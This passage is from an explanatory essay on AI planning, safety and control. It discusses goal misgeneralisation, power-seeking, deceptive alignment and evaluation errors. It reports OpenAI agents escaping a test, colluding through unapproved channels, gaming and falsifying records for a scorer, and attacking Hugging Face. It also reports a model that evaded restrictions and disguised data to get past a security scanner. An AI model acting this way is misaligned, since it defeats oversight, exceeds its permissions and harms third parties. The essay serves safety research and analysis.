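Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Translation and protein classification don't seem to need planning, at least at the level systems had reached in 2022, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. The risks of planners might also push developers towards other designs. He adds that people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. Many would have expected a system to need high-level planning to play the strategy game StarCraft, yet it was unclear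 whether AlphaStar, which plays it well, was planning. He writes that it would be a substantial source of comfort if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

### What a reward for right answers teaches

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested what a language model learns when its reward depends almost entirely on its final answer. They started with a model trained to predict text and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model earned reward for answering correctly and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places, but the reward did not depend on how it reasoned.

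For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. Training then gave response $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are over all 16 responses. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose four of the 16 responses include a check of the result, and three of those four are right, compared with three of the other twelve. Each right response scores 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Responses with a check score 0.77 on average and the others −0.26, so training makes checking more common even though checking is not itself rewarded. If all 16 responses are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

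During training, the model's accuracy on a competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. The earlier version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, reports that the number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold from the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became common only after about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps.

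These word counts are a crude measure. Longer responses tend to contain more of every word, and the list includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses. Guo and colleagues also doubled the maximum response length after about 8,200 steps, which they say caused a jump in both length and performance. This change may also partly explain the late surge in "wait".

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for specific behaviours instead of words. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models had similarly low scores at first, but after the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

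Before this training, Qwen already showed four behaviours more often than Llama did: checking results, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. When the experimenters showed Llama examples of these behaviours before its reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong solutions worked just as well if they contained the behaviours. Examples padded with meaningless text didn't help, so the benefit wasn't simply due to longer responses.

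However, when the examples contained all four behaviours, training made backtracking and checking more common but subgoals and working backwards rarer. Subgoals and working backwards each persisted when the examples paired them only with backtracking. Subgoals probably matter more in a task that takes days than in a puzzle with four numbers, so we can't infer from the Countdown result which behaviours training on longer tasks would strengthen.

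A model comes close to planning, as defined earlier, when it tries several combinations, calculates where each leads and keeps one that reaches the target. But it does this in text, where abandoning a bad idea wastes only some computation. An agent working on a real database can't undo a deletion, so it has to predict the bad outcome before acting.

We also can't assume that the written reasoning produced the answer, as the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) indicates. The paper uses a second model as a verifier, which tries to predict the answer from the question and the written reasoning. The text can also leave out part of the process. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks like "too high" about its results and tried one combination after another until it found a solution, though it still seemed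 to be evaluating its attempts.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training creates abilities or makes existing ones more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem is

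$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model can improve on this measure for one attempt and get worse for many. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and the trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with one attempt | 5% | 45% |
| Average success with 128 attempts | 99.9% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal on every benchmark they tested. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. The original models also assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning.

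Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. In one set of problems, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest ones that the models had solved. The original model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid argument. The pattern was the same for coding problems, where guessing is almost useless because a program has to pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning.

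Other researchers dispute this, including two groups cited in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026). In 2025, Yuan and colleagues argued that models learn new skills by combining old ones, and Wen and colleagues argued that rewarding answers implicitly encourages correct reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its original abilities. *What Outcome RL Buys* (October 2026) is closer to the view of Yue and colleagues. Its subtitle lists what training provides as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

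Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. If a model could already reverse a list and double a number, and training teaches it to do one after the other, we can call that a new skill or a new use of old ones. Planning mostly consists of combinations like this, so an agent might plan for unfamiliar tasks without having any ability its original model lacked.

Reliability also matters in deployment, where an agent often can't make 128 attempts and keep the best. Suppose a task requires ten good decisions in a row. An agent that gets each one right 60% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time, while one that gets each right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. So even if training only made existing reasoning more frequent, it could turn a model that plans occasionally into an agent that plans dependably. If Yue and colleagues are right, though, the agent's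 plans can't depart far from what the original model might have written.

Their evidence doesn't settle what happens to agents trained on long tasks. They tested models on self-contained problems in mathematics, programming and image understanding, where the environment doesn't change while the model works. They suggest that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

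### What long tasks reveal

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long tasks take skilled people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's *50% time horizon*. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

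The trend is clear, but the latest value is uncertain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction to its method in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The hours measure how long a person would need for a task, not how long the agent works, and the agent fails half the time on tasks at its horizon.

Even so, completing such tasks takes either very reliable steps or a way to recover from mistakes. If a 16-hour task consists of 64 steps of 15 minutes each and the agent can't recover from an error, each step must succeed 98.9% of the time for the agent to finish half its attempts. An agent that can notice a failed approach and find another could make many more mistakes and still finish. Success on a long task is therefore a sign of planning.

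Recovering from errors doesn't prove that an agent plans, because it may be reacting to one step at a time. Suppose a program has 200 failing tests. The agent runs them, reads the first error message, makes the usual repair for that kind of error and runs them again. It may save someone days of work without ever considering what a repair will lead to. It uses the tests to evaluate its repairs and each new error message to choose what to do next.

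The plan may also come from the *scaffold*, the software around the model that controls its inputs and when it acts. A scaffold might split a task into 20 parts, give each to a fresh copy of the model, reject work that fails a test and request another attempt. The model then only has to complete short tasks. The model and scaffold together might count as planning even if the model alone does not.

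Changing the task partway through, much as psychologists change the value of a reward, would give better evidence. An experimenter could give the agent a task with a tempting shortcut that makes a later step impossible, see whether the agent avoids the shortcut, and then change the final goal so that the shortcut becomes harmless. A planner should start using the shortcut without further training, whereas an agent that has learned to avoid such shortcuts should keep avoiding them. Running the same test with a simpler scaffold would help to show which part of the system was planning.

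### What current planning tests measure

Puzzles give researchers more control than long tasks do. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) used Sudoku, mazes and a set of questions called ProsQA to test language models' ability to look ahead. In Sudoku, a number may seem to fit in the first empty cell but leave no valid choice for a later one. A model that writes its solution in order has to commit to the first number before it reaches the later cell.

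One study compared a standard model with two that received extra computation. The first of these ran several extra steps of internal computation at chosen points before writing its next token, and it was trained to use those steps to predict the tokens that would follow. The other, labelled "pause" here, did not learn to predict later tokens in this way.

| Test | Standard model | Pause | Trained look-ahead |
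|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Training models to look ahead nearly tripled their success rate in full-sized Sudoku, while extra computation alone made no difference. The trained models still failed about two thirds of the puzzles, and looking ahead helped only a little in mazes. These models learned from correct solutions instead of rewards, and their scores don't show whether they compared alternatives. The results support the claim that models that respond quickly have trouble when an early choice depends on later ones, but a deployed agent could also deal with this by writing out its reasoning first.

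Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked why language models seem to plan only a short way ahead. They argue that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to the model, since models write differently from people. At first the model is uncertain how to continue, so it relies on general expectations. As its own text accumulates, the context becomes more familiar and its plan settles. An early plan may therefore be a poor guide to what the model eventually writes.

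To test this, they had two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters make 60 guesses in a row at the heights of random British adults. They then tried to predict later guesses from the models' earlier activations. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead, but when they always predicted eight tokens ahead, accuracy rose as the sequence went on. By the end, the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model's later guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

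Yan and colleagues call this planning, but it is weaker than look-ahead, because a later number can be predictable without influencing the present one. They always took the model's most likely next token, which can make models repeat themselves. A model stuck repeating 172, 168, 175 would be perfectly predictable without planning. They asked for independent guesses to reduce this problem, but they didn't alter the activations to see whether the later guesses would change.

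Their second experiment gave the models 64 numbers drawn at random around a fixed average and had them continue the list. When the average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but it averaged 9.4 when Llama was given numbers it had written itself, as the theory predicts. For an average of −30, however, Llama's first number moved further from the right value. Qwen's first numbers changed in the expected direction for most of the averages tested, but none of the changes was statistically significant. These results give the theory mixed support, and continuing a list of random numbers is very different from a task in which an agent has to choose between courses of action.

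Neither study tests whether agents plan during long tasks. The puzzle results concern foresight within a single answer, and the number experiments concern how well activations predict text. METR's tasks are closer to real work, but they don't show how the agent chose its actions.

### What might make planning unnecessary

Even if planning is useful, developers have several ways to avoid running it at every decision. One is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of another model or of a slower version of itself. A model trained only on a planner's final answers, without the reasoning, can learn to give similar answers quickly without deliberating. This has worked well for the chess networks trained on search results. Distillation suits tasks that come up often and change little, such as classifying customer complaints.

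However, distillation doesn't always remove deliberation. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, of which some 600,000 contain worked-out reasoning. The mathematics examples average 6,094 tokens. The smaller models therefore learned to write out their reasoning, so deliberation took less compute and became more widely available. The developers left out the reasoning for simple messages such as "hello". Yue and colleagues found that distillation can give a model reasoning patterns it didn't have before, which the reinforcement learning they tested did not do.

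Developers can also write the plan themselves. In a *fixed workflow*, ordinary software determines the order of the steps, and a model carries out each one. To process an invoice, for example, the software might have a model extract the amount, compare it with the purchase order, and send any mismatch to a person. This works when developers can list the steps and common exceptions in advance. If an invoice refers to a contract that changes what the amounts mean, the workflow fails unless a person or a more flexible agent takes over.

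K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who studies the long-term effects of technology, argued in 2019 that general AI could take the form of many specialised services instead of one general agent. A service that translates documents or designs a part needs only a limited task and a limited view of the world. This approach works for tasks that divide into pieces with clear inputs and outputs, including much of science and engineering.

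Dividing the work among several systems doesn't necessarily eliminate planning, though. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with four systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and the last divides the chosen plan into tasks. No single system is trying to increase the company's earnings lawfully, but together they form plans, predict the consequences and choose one.

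The arrangement has a safety advantage because a person can inspect a proposed plan or take over one of the steps. Carlsmith expects competition to weaken this advantage as AI systems become faster and people slow them down. Drexler disagrees with him on some of these points, including how useful general agents are, but Carlsmith notes that many of the arguments in Drexler's report concern agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals. A developer could want a planner even for a task with a clear end.

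Thinking takes tokens and time, which also works against planning, especially on easy tasks. If a quick reply takes 50 tokens, a response as long as DeepSeek's average mathematics example takes about 120 times as many, and the user has to wait for it. DeepSeek-R1 uses fewer tokens on simple problems than on hard ones, but Guo and colleagues report that it still sometimes overthinks simple questions. Developers therefore have good reason to train agents to recognise when a quick response is enough.

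| Way of avoiding planning | Tasks it covers | Where planning remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation into quick responses | Frequent tasks with stable patterns | Rare tasks, or familiar ones whose goal has changed |
| Fixed workflows | Tasks whose steps are known in advance | Exceptions that nobody wrote into the workflow |
| Narrow services | Work that divides into clear parts | Deciding which parts are needed and how to combine them |
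| Saving the cost of thinking | Cheap or urgent tasks, and mistakes that are easy to fix | Valuable tasks where a mistake is expensive |

These methods probably cover most individual decisions, because even an unusual project consists largely of routine steps. They cover less of the work that developers most want to automate, where new problems keep arising and a bad early choice can ruin days of effort. Agents built for such work will most likely rely on habits for the routine steps and plan for the exceptions. Such an agent might plan at only a few decisions in a thousand, so observing it on ordinary work would reveal little about how it plans when it meets an obstacle its habits can't handle.

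## What happens when a planner has the wrong goal?

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward and finds the usual door locked. A robot acting from habit would push at the door again or stop, while one that plans would consider other ways in and take the service lift. Planning makes the robot more useful if someone locked the door by mistake, but if staff locked it because of an infection on the ward, the robot has bypassed a safeguard.

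The robot planned well, but it had the wrong goal. Its designers wanted it to deliver medicine only when staff permitted it. Staff always gave permission in training, so a robot that just aimed to get medicine to the ward would have earned the same reward. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training, and it competently pursues that goal in new situations.

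| Robot | Door locked by mistake | Door locked as a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Acts from habit | Medicine arrives late | Safeguard holds |
| Plans to get medicine to the ward | Finds another way in | Gets round the safeguard |
| Plans to deliver when staff permit | Asks, then finds another way in | Asks, then waits |

Goal misgeneralisation differs from a lack of skill, which would leave the robot stuck at the door, and from a faulty reward, which favours the wrong behaviour even in training. Here the reward was right every time, and nobody watching the robot in training would have noticed a problem. The term doesn't imply planning, since a habit can also carry an agent competently towards the wrong thing. But planning makes the error harder to contain, because an agent that plans can look for a way around an obstacle that would stop one acting from habit.

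### Subgoals that nobody rewarded

A planner may also take steps that are useful only because of what they make possible later. These are called *instrumental subgoals*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals would share some of them, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

Suppose staff switch the robot off partway through 10% of its deliveries, and it completes all the others. Covering its off switch would prevent these shutdowns but make it drop the medicine 2% of the time. A planner that knows these figures predicts a success rate of 90% with the switch uncovered and 98% with it covered. If it values only success, it covers the switch, though nobody has ever rewarded it for that. If staff switched it off on only 1% of deliveries, it would leave the switch uncovered. A robot that acts from habit might also learn to cover its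 switch, but only if it had tried this in training and earned more reward afterwards.

The argument assumes four things about the planner. Its model includes the agent itself and the people who oversee it. Its goal extends far enough into the future for the subgoal to be useful. Its search is wide enough to find the plan, and the planner has no stronger tendency that stops it from carrying out the plan.

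Many agents have no model of their overseers. The Sokoban agent represents boxes and walls, so extra computation would never lead it to a plan about the engineers who can stop the program. Richens and colleagues showed that agents needn't learn rare transitions, so even a very competent agent may have learned little about being switched off if this rarely happened in training. Language models, however, learn from text about companies, supervisors and people shutting down AI systems. Carlsmith calls an accurate enough understanding of these things *strategic awareness*. It is less clear that a model uses this knowledge while repairing a database, because a network can hold information without using it.

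As for how far ahead the goal reaches, suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step. It could spend 20 steps removing a restriction, earning nothing meanwhile, and then earn 2 units per step. In a task of $T$ steps, the detour pays if

$$2(T-20) > T$$

which means that the task must last more than 40 steps. Sceptics point out that developers train agents on tasks lasting a week at most, so agents should learn to collect reward within the task, without developing ambitions that last for years. This is a good reason to doubt that current training produces agents that wait years for an opportunity. But a goal that ends with the task can still reach far enough if the restriction affects the task itself. Greater skill also shortens the detour. An agent that could remove the restriction in 2 steps would gain by doing so in any task longer than 4.

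One objection is that practical planners compare only a few options, mostly ones their habits suggest. If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning also keeps a language model's reasoning close to what the original model might have written. However, the original model learned from text that includes many accounts of people getting round rules. Suppose one candidate plan in 10,000 involves disabling a safeguard. An agent that considers 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, but among a thousand such agents, at least one is almost certain to find it. Even then, that agent may have a better option. Asking a nurse for the key may work better than covering a switch, and countries with conflicting goals usually trade and negotiate instead of fighting. This is reassuring only to the extent that other people could still set back the agent's goals if it chose conflict.

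Developers also train models to refuse harmful actions, and that tendency might override a plan that otherwise looks good, much as a preference for safe play made Leela's network discard winning moves. But the tendency has to cover the plan in question. A robot that has learned not to force locked doors may take the lift instead, which has the same result but doesn't resemble anything it learned to avoid. A planner that searches more widely is more likely to find such an alternative. A tendency to avoid certain outcomes, such as entering wards that staff have closed, would be more reliable, because the planner could predict that taking the lift leads to the same outcome.

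### Deception needs a model of the listener

A false report helps an agent only if somebody would have acted on the truth, so a planner that deceives has to anticipate how people will respond. Suppose a coding agent has broken a rule, and finished work is worth 10 to it. If it admits what it did, its supervisor accepts the work half the time, which is worth 5 on average. If it hides the breach, it gets the full 10 unless the supervisor finds out, which costs it 20. With a probability $c$ of discovery, hiding is worth

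$$10(1-c) - 20c = 10 - 30c$$

This exceeds 5 when $c$ is below 1/6. To make the comparison, the agent has to predict what the supervisor will check and do. It would hide the breach from a careless supervisor and admit it to a careful one.

An agent can also mislead people out of habit, without making such predictions. If raters gave more reward to reports that sounded complete, an agent might learn to write that all tests passed whether or not it had run them. It would probably write the same thing to a supervisor who always checks. Researchers can therefore get some evidence about which kind of deception an agent is using by telling it how closely someone will inspect its work and seeing whether its honesty changes.

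Hubinger and colleagues described a more ambitious kind of deception in 2019, which they called *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned optimiser does what training rewards only so that training won't change its objective. They gave three conditions for this: the optimiser's objective must extend beyond its next parameter update, it must model that training is selecting it for some objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point. An agent can hide one broken rule without meeting any of these conditions, so evidence that agents tell such lies is only weak evidence for deceptive alignment.

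### What optimal policies do

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the idea of shared subgoals mathematically. Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, "off" has the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, the best policy is to stay on.

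Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for finite environments with a certain symmetry, which is roughly that the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another. They define a state's *power* as

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_R$ is an average over reward functions $R$, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy for $R$. The fraction turns a discounted total into an average per step. In the example, the agent's power is 3.75 while it is on and 2.5 once it is off.

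The theorem concerns what the best policy does, however the agent computes it. A lookup table that contains "stay on" is as optimal as a planner that works out that it should stay on, and ordinary training could produce the table if staying on had earned more reward. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think planners are more dangerous than agents that act from habit. It also weights every assignment of rewards equally, whereas developers choose theirs, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues caution that they haven't proved that superintelligent agents would seek power.

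The theorem does support a claim about environments, namely that keeping options open helps with most goals. The concern about planners also depends on a planner being able to keep its options open the first time this matters, before it has been rewarded for doing so.

### Can anyone test such an agent safely?

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies this concern to agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. If developers tell such an agent to maximise its reward and may later withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove people from the process when it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues argue that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

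CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre where Cohen worked, discusses the difficulty of finding out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, describes a similar dilemma. A test in a real environment could cause irreversible harm, but an agent in an artificial one may recognise the test and behave well, as people do in job interviews.

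For example, suppose an agent assigns a value of 100 to escaping control and −10 to being caught trying in a test. If it assigns probability $p$ to an opportunity being real, it tries to escape when $100p > 10(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 9%. If it can't tell tests from real opportunities, and developers run 99 tests for every real opportunity, $p$ is 1% and the agent behaves well every time. The tests would then deter the agent, but they wouldn't show developers what it would do if it learned to spot them.

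Developers can test weaker agents first and watch how their behaviour changes with capability. This could reveal a dangerous tendency early, but the trend may stop being informative once agents begin to recognise tests. Developers can also examine an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Many agents write out their plans, but this text may be incomplete, and the plans researchers have found in language models' activations are very short.

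The claim also depends on the kind of agent. According to LawZero's *Michael Cohen*, an AI safety organisation's profile of the researcher, his results concern algorithms that plan explicitly over the long term with a learned world model. Under several assumptions, such an algorithm would probably interfere with some of its observations and compete with people for the resources to keep doing so. In most of his research, Cohen looks for agents that violate those assumptions, with some success. A language model that plans at only a few decisions in a thousand may not satisfy them.

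A ban would also require regulators to decide which agents count as long-term planners, and even researchers with full access to a network find this difficult. *Position* proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which regulators could measure more easily. But such a rule would also cover agents that carry out long but harmless routines from habit.

### The attack on Hugging Face

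In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main accounts, both from August, are a technical report by OpenAI and a study by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

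OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness and retrieve a code as proof. Some of these tasks were impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from this unsolved group.

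OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found an unapproved way to exchange messages. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the codes without solving the tasks. They had also read the paper that describes the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its code. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check. The agents still spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

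The incident fits only half of Cohen and colleagues' dilemma. The test did cause harm outside the laboratory, but it didn't conceal the agents' dangerous tendency. They misbehaved openly even though they knew someone was evaluating them. These agents may have been less capable than the ones Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

### Planning or practised habits?

The best evidence of planning is how the agents treated the codes. Submitting one would apparently have earned full marks, and an agent that only repeated what had worked before might have submitted one. These agents instead treated the codes as nearly worthless because of something they had read. They even warned newcomers not to look at their own codes, in case the scorer later penalized them for looking. This resembles passing the devaluation test used with animals. The evidence is incomplete because Wijk and colleagues didn't establish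 what the agents finally submitted, and many runs ended abruptly.

Some projects also made sense only as preparation for later steps. Agents built easier versions of the programs they had to attack before they had any way to install those versions. They ran experiments on the scorer that would produce results only after their own runs had ended, so that other agents could use the results. One agent considered sacrificing its run in this way while it still had a very large budget left. It compared the value of the information to the group with its own chance of passing, wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero", and agreed to the sacrifice. In its written reasoning, the agent formed two courses of action, predicted their results and chose between them, but nobody altered that reasoning to check that the comparison caused the decision.

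Such sacrifices also bear on the claim that agents will try to stay in operation. That claim treats continued operation as a means to a goal, so a planner should give it up when doing so serves the goal better, as some of these agents did. The claim doesn't explain why an agent would give up its own run to help agents with different tasks. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an approved tool and thinks they generalised from this to collaborating through unapproved channels. If so, helping other agents may itself have been a misgeneralised goal.

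OpenAI's review of training gives more support to the habit explanation. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a post, but the interface provided no way to do this. The agent gave itself administrator access, changed the time and received a reward. Another agent had to recreate a hidden program. It got access to the original, copied it and also received a reward. Over one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly explored parts of their environment that were off limits. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

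So when an agent in the July test looked for unapproved tools or left a message for others, it may have been repeating something that training had reinforced. This makes the incident weaker evidence for the subgoal argument, which concerns steps nobody has rewarded. The incident also isn't a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was sometimes wrong during training.

OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message exchange when their tasks were harder or when they could reason for longer. Longer reasoning could allow more planning, but it also allows more attempts. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of trying something forbidden at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps, even if it has no foresight.

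The message exchange also let the group find routes that few agents would have found alone. One agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and others reproduced it. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the exchange for several hours soon joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 44 were exploring opportunistically and 25 were following assignments or a division of labour. An AI system assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. A group like this can try many possibilities and keep what works even if most of its members look only a step or two ahead.

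The agents' attempts at deception show how limited their model of their overseers was. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they had misunderstood. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, although OpenAI staff could have stopped every run. They also discussed the deception openly in their written reasoning and did not seem concerned that a scorer might read it. The clearest sign that they anticipated a human reader is that some gave harmful material an innocent description when they sent it to Hugging Face.

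The agents had some tendency to avoid causing harm, but it was usually too weak to stop them. One agent refused to take part because it recognised the attack as malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a third objected that this would be manipulative. Most of the agents that recognised the attack as outside their task carried on. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software it uses for customers could reduce their propensity to break into infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. These experiments were preliminary, but they suggest that the models could have had a much stronger tendency to avoid such behaviour.

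Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. They found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the attacking agents' point of view. They didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so that part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's account.

### Persistence on longer tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes similar behaviour in a model that the company's staff were using for long tasks. Earlier models stopped at a barrier and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying, like the hospital robot that plans. In one case, a user told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, while the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for a public submission on GitHub. The model followed the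 benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up when restrictions blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in them and then posted the results publicly.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions. The model disguised what it was sending and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. This is better evidence of planning than the hour of attempts, because the model identified what had stopped it and changed its approach. But a model could also have learned in training how to respond to a blocked request.

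Not every violation served a plan. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember better kept them following restrictions for longer. Some violations may have come from forgetting a restriction rather than from a conflicting goal. In a later replay with new safeguards, the model found that a resource was missing and began exploring other machines without a good reason, which looks more like a habit of searching than part of a plan.

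OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. Reviewing the whole sequence is useful against a planner because each step can look acceptable even when the whole plan does not. It can also catch a persistent habit, because the monitor only has to assess where the actions are leading, not how the agent chose them.

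## How searching over plans exploits errors in their evaluation

A planner can choose badly even when its goal is right. It rarely has access to a plan's true value, so it scores each plan using its predictions and picks the highest-scoring one. Some scores are too high and others too low, and plans with inflated scores are more likely to be picked. The planner therefore tends to overrate the plan it picks, even if its scores are right on average, an effect known as the *optimiser's curse*.

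### Picking the highest score

Suppose the hospital robot compares routes that are all worth 0, and its scores contain random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 among 10 routes and about 3.2 among 1,000, only because the wider search finds a larger error.

Plans usually do differ in value. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, half the variation in the scores is real, so on average the chosen plan is worth half its score:

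| Plans compared | Best score if all are worth 0 | Best score if values vary | True worth of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

After a wider search, the chosen plan falls further short of its estimated value, but it is still better than the plan a narrower search would have found. Overestimates do more damage when the planner could have chosen a plan whose value it had estimated reliably. Suppose the robot has accurately estimated from experience that its usual route is worth 2, and it also considers 100 unfamiliar routes that are really worth 0. There is a 90% chance that at least one of them scores above 2, in which case the robot abandons a good route for a worthless one. With only 10 unfamiliar routes, the chance is 21%.

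A planner with a good estimate of its evaluation errors could lower the scores of unfamiliar plans before comparing them. But a wide search also tends to find plans for which that estimate is too low.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are practically impossible under a normal distribution but can occasionally occur under a *heavy-tailed* one. For example, a route planner's estimates might be off by a minute or two for most journeys, but a mistake in its map might make one route through a solid wall appear to save an hour.

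Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such errors can remove all the benefit of selection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Write a plan's score as its true value $V$ plus an error $X$. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[\,V \mid V + X \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

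As the threshold $t$ rises, plans that score above it become no better on average than plans picked at random. But if the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected plans grows without limit.

The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a very high score. With normal errors, it is a good plan that also got a lucky error. With heavy-tailed errors, it is an ordinary plan with one enormous error. To see how much this matters, keep the true values as before and suppose that the error exceeds any number $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^3$:

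| Plans compared | Best score, normal errors | True worth | Best score, heavy-tailed errors | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
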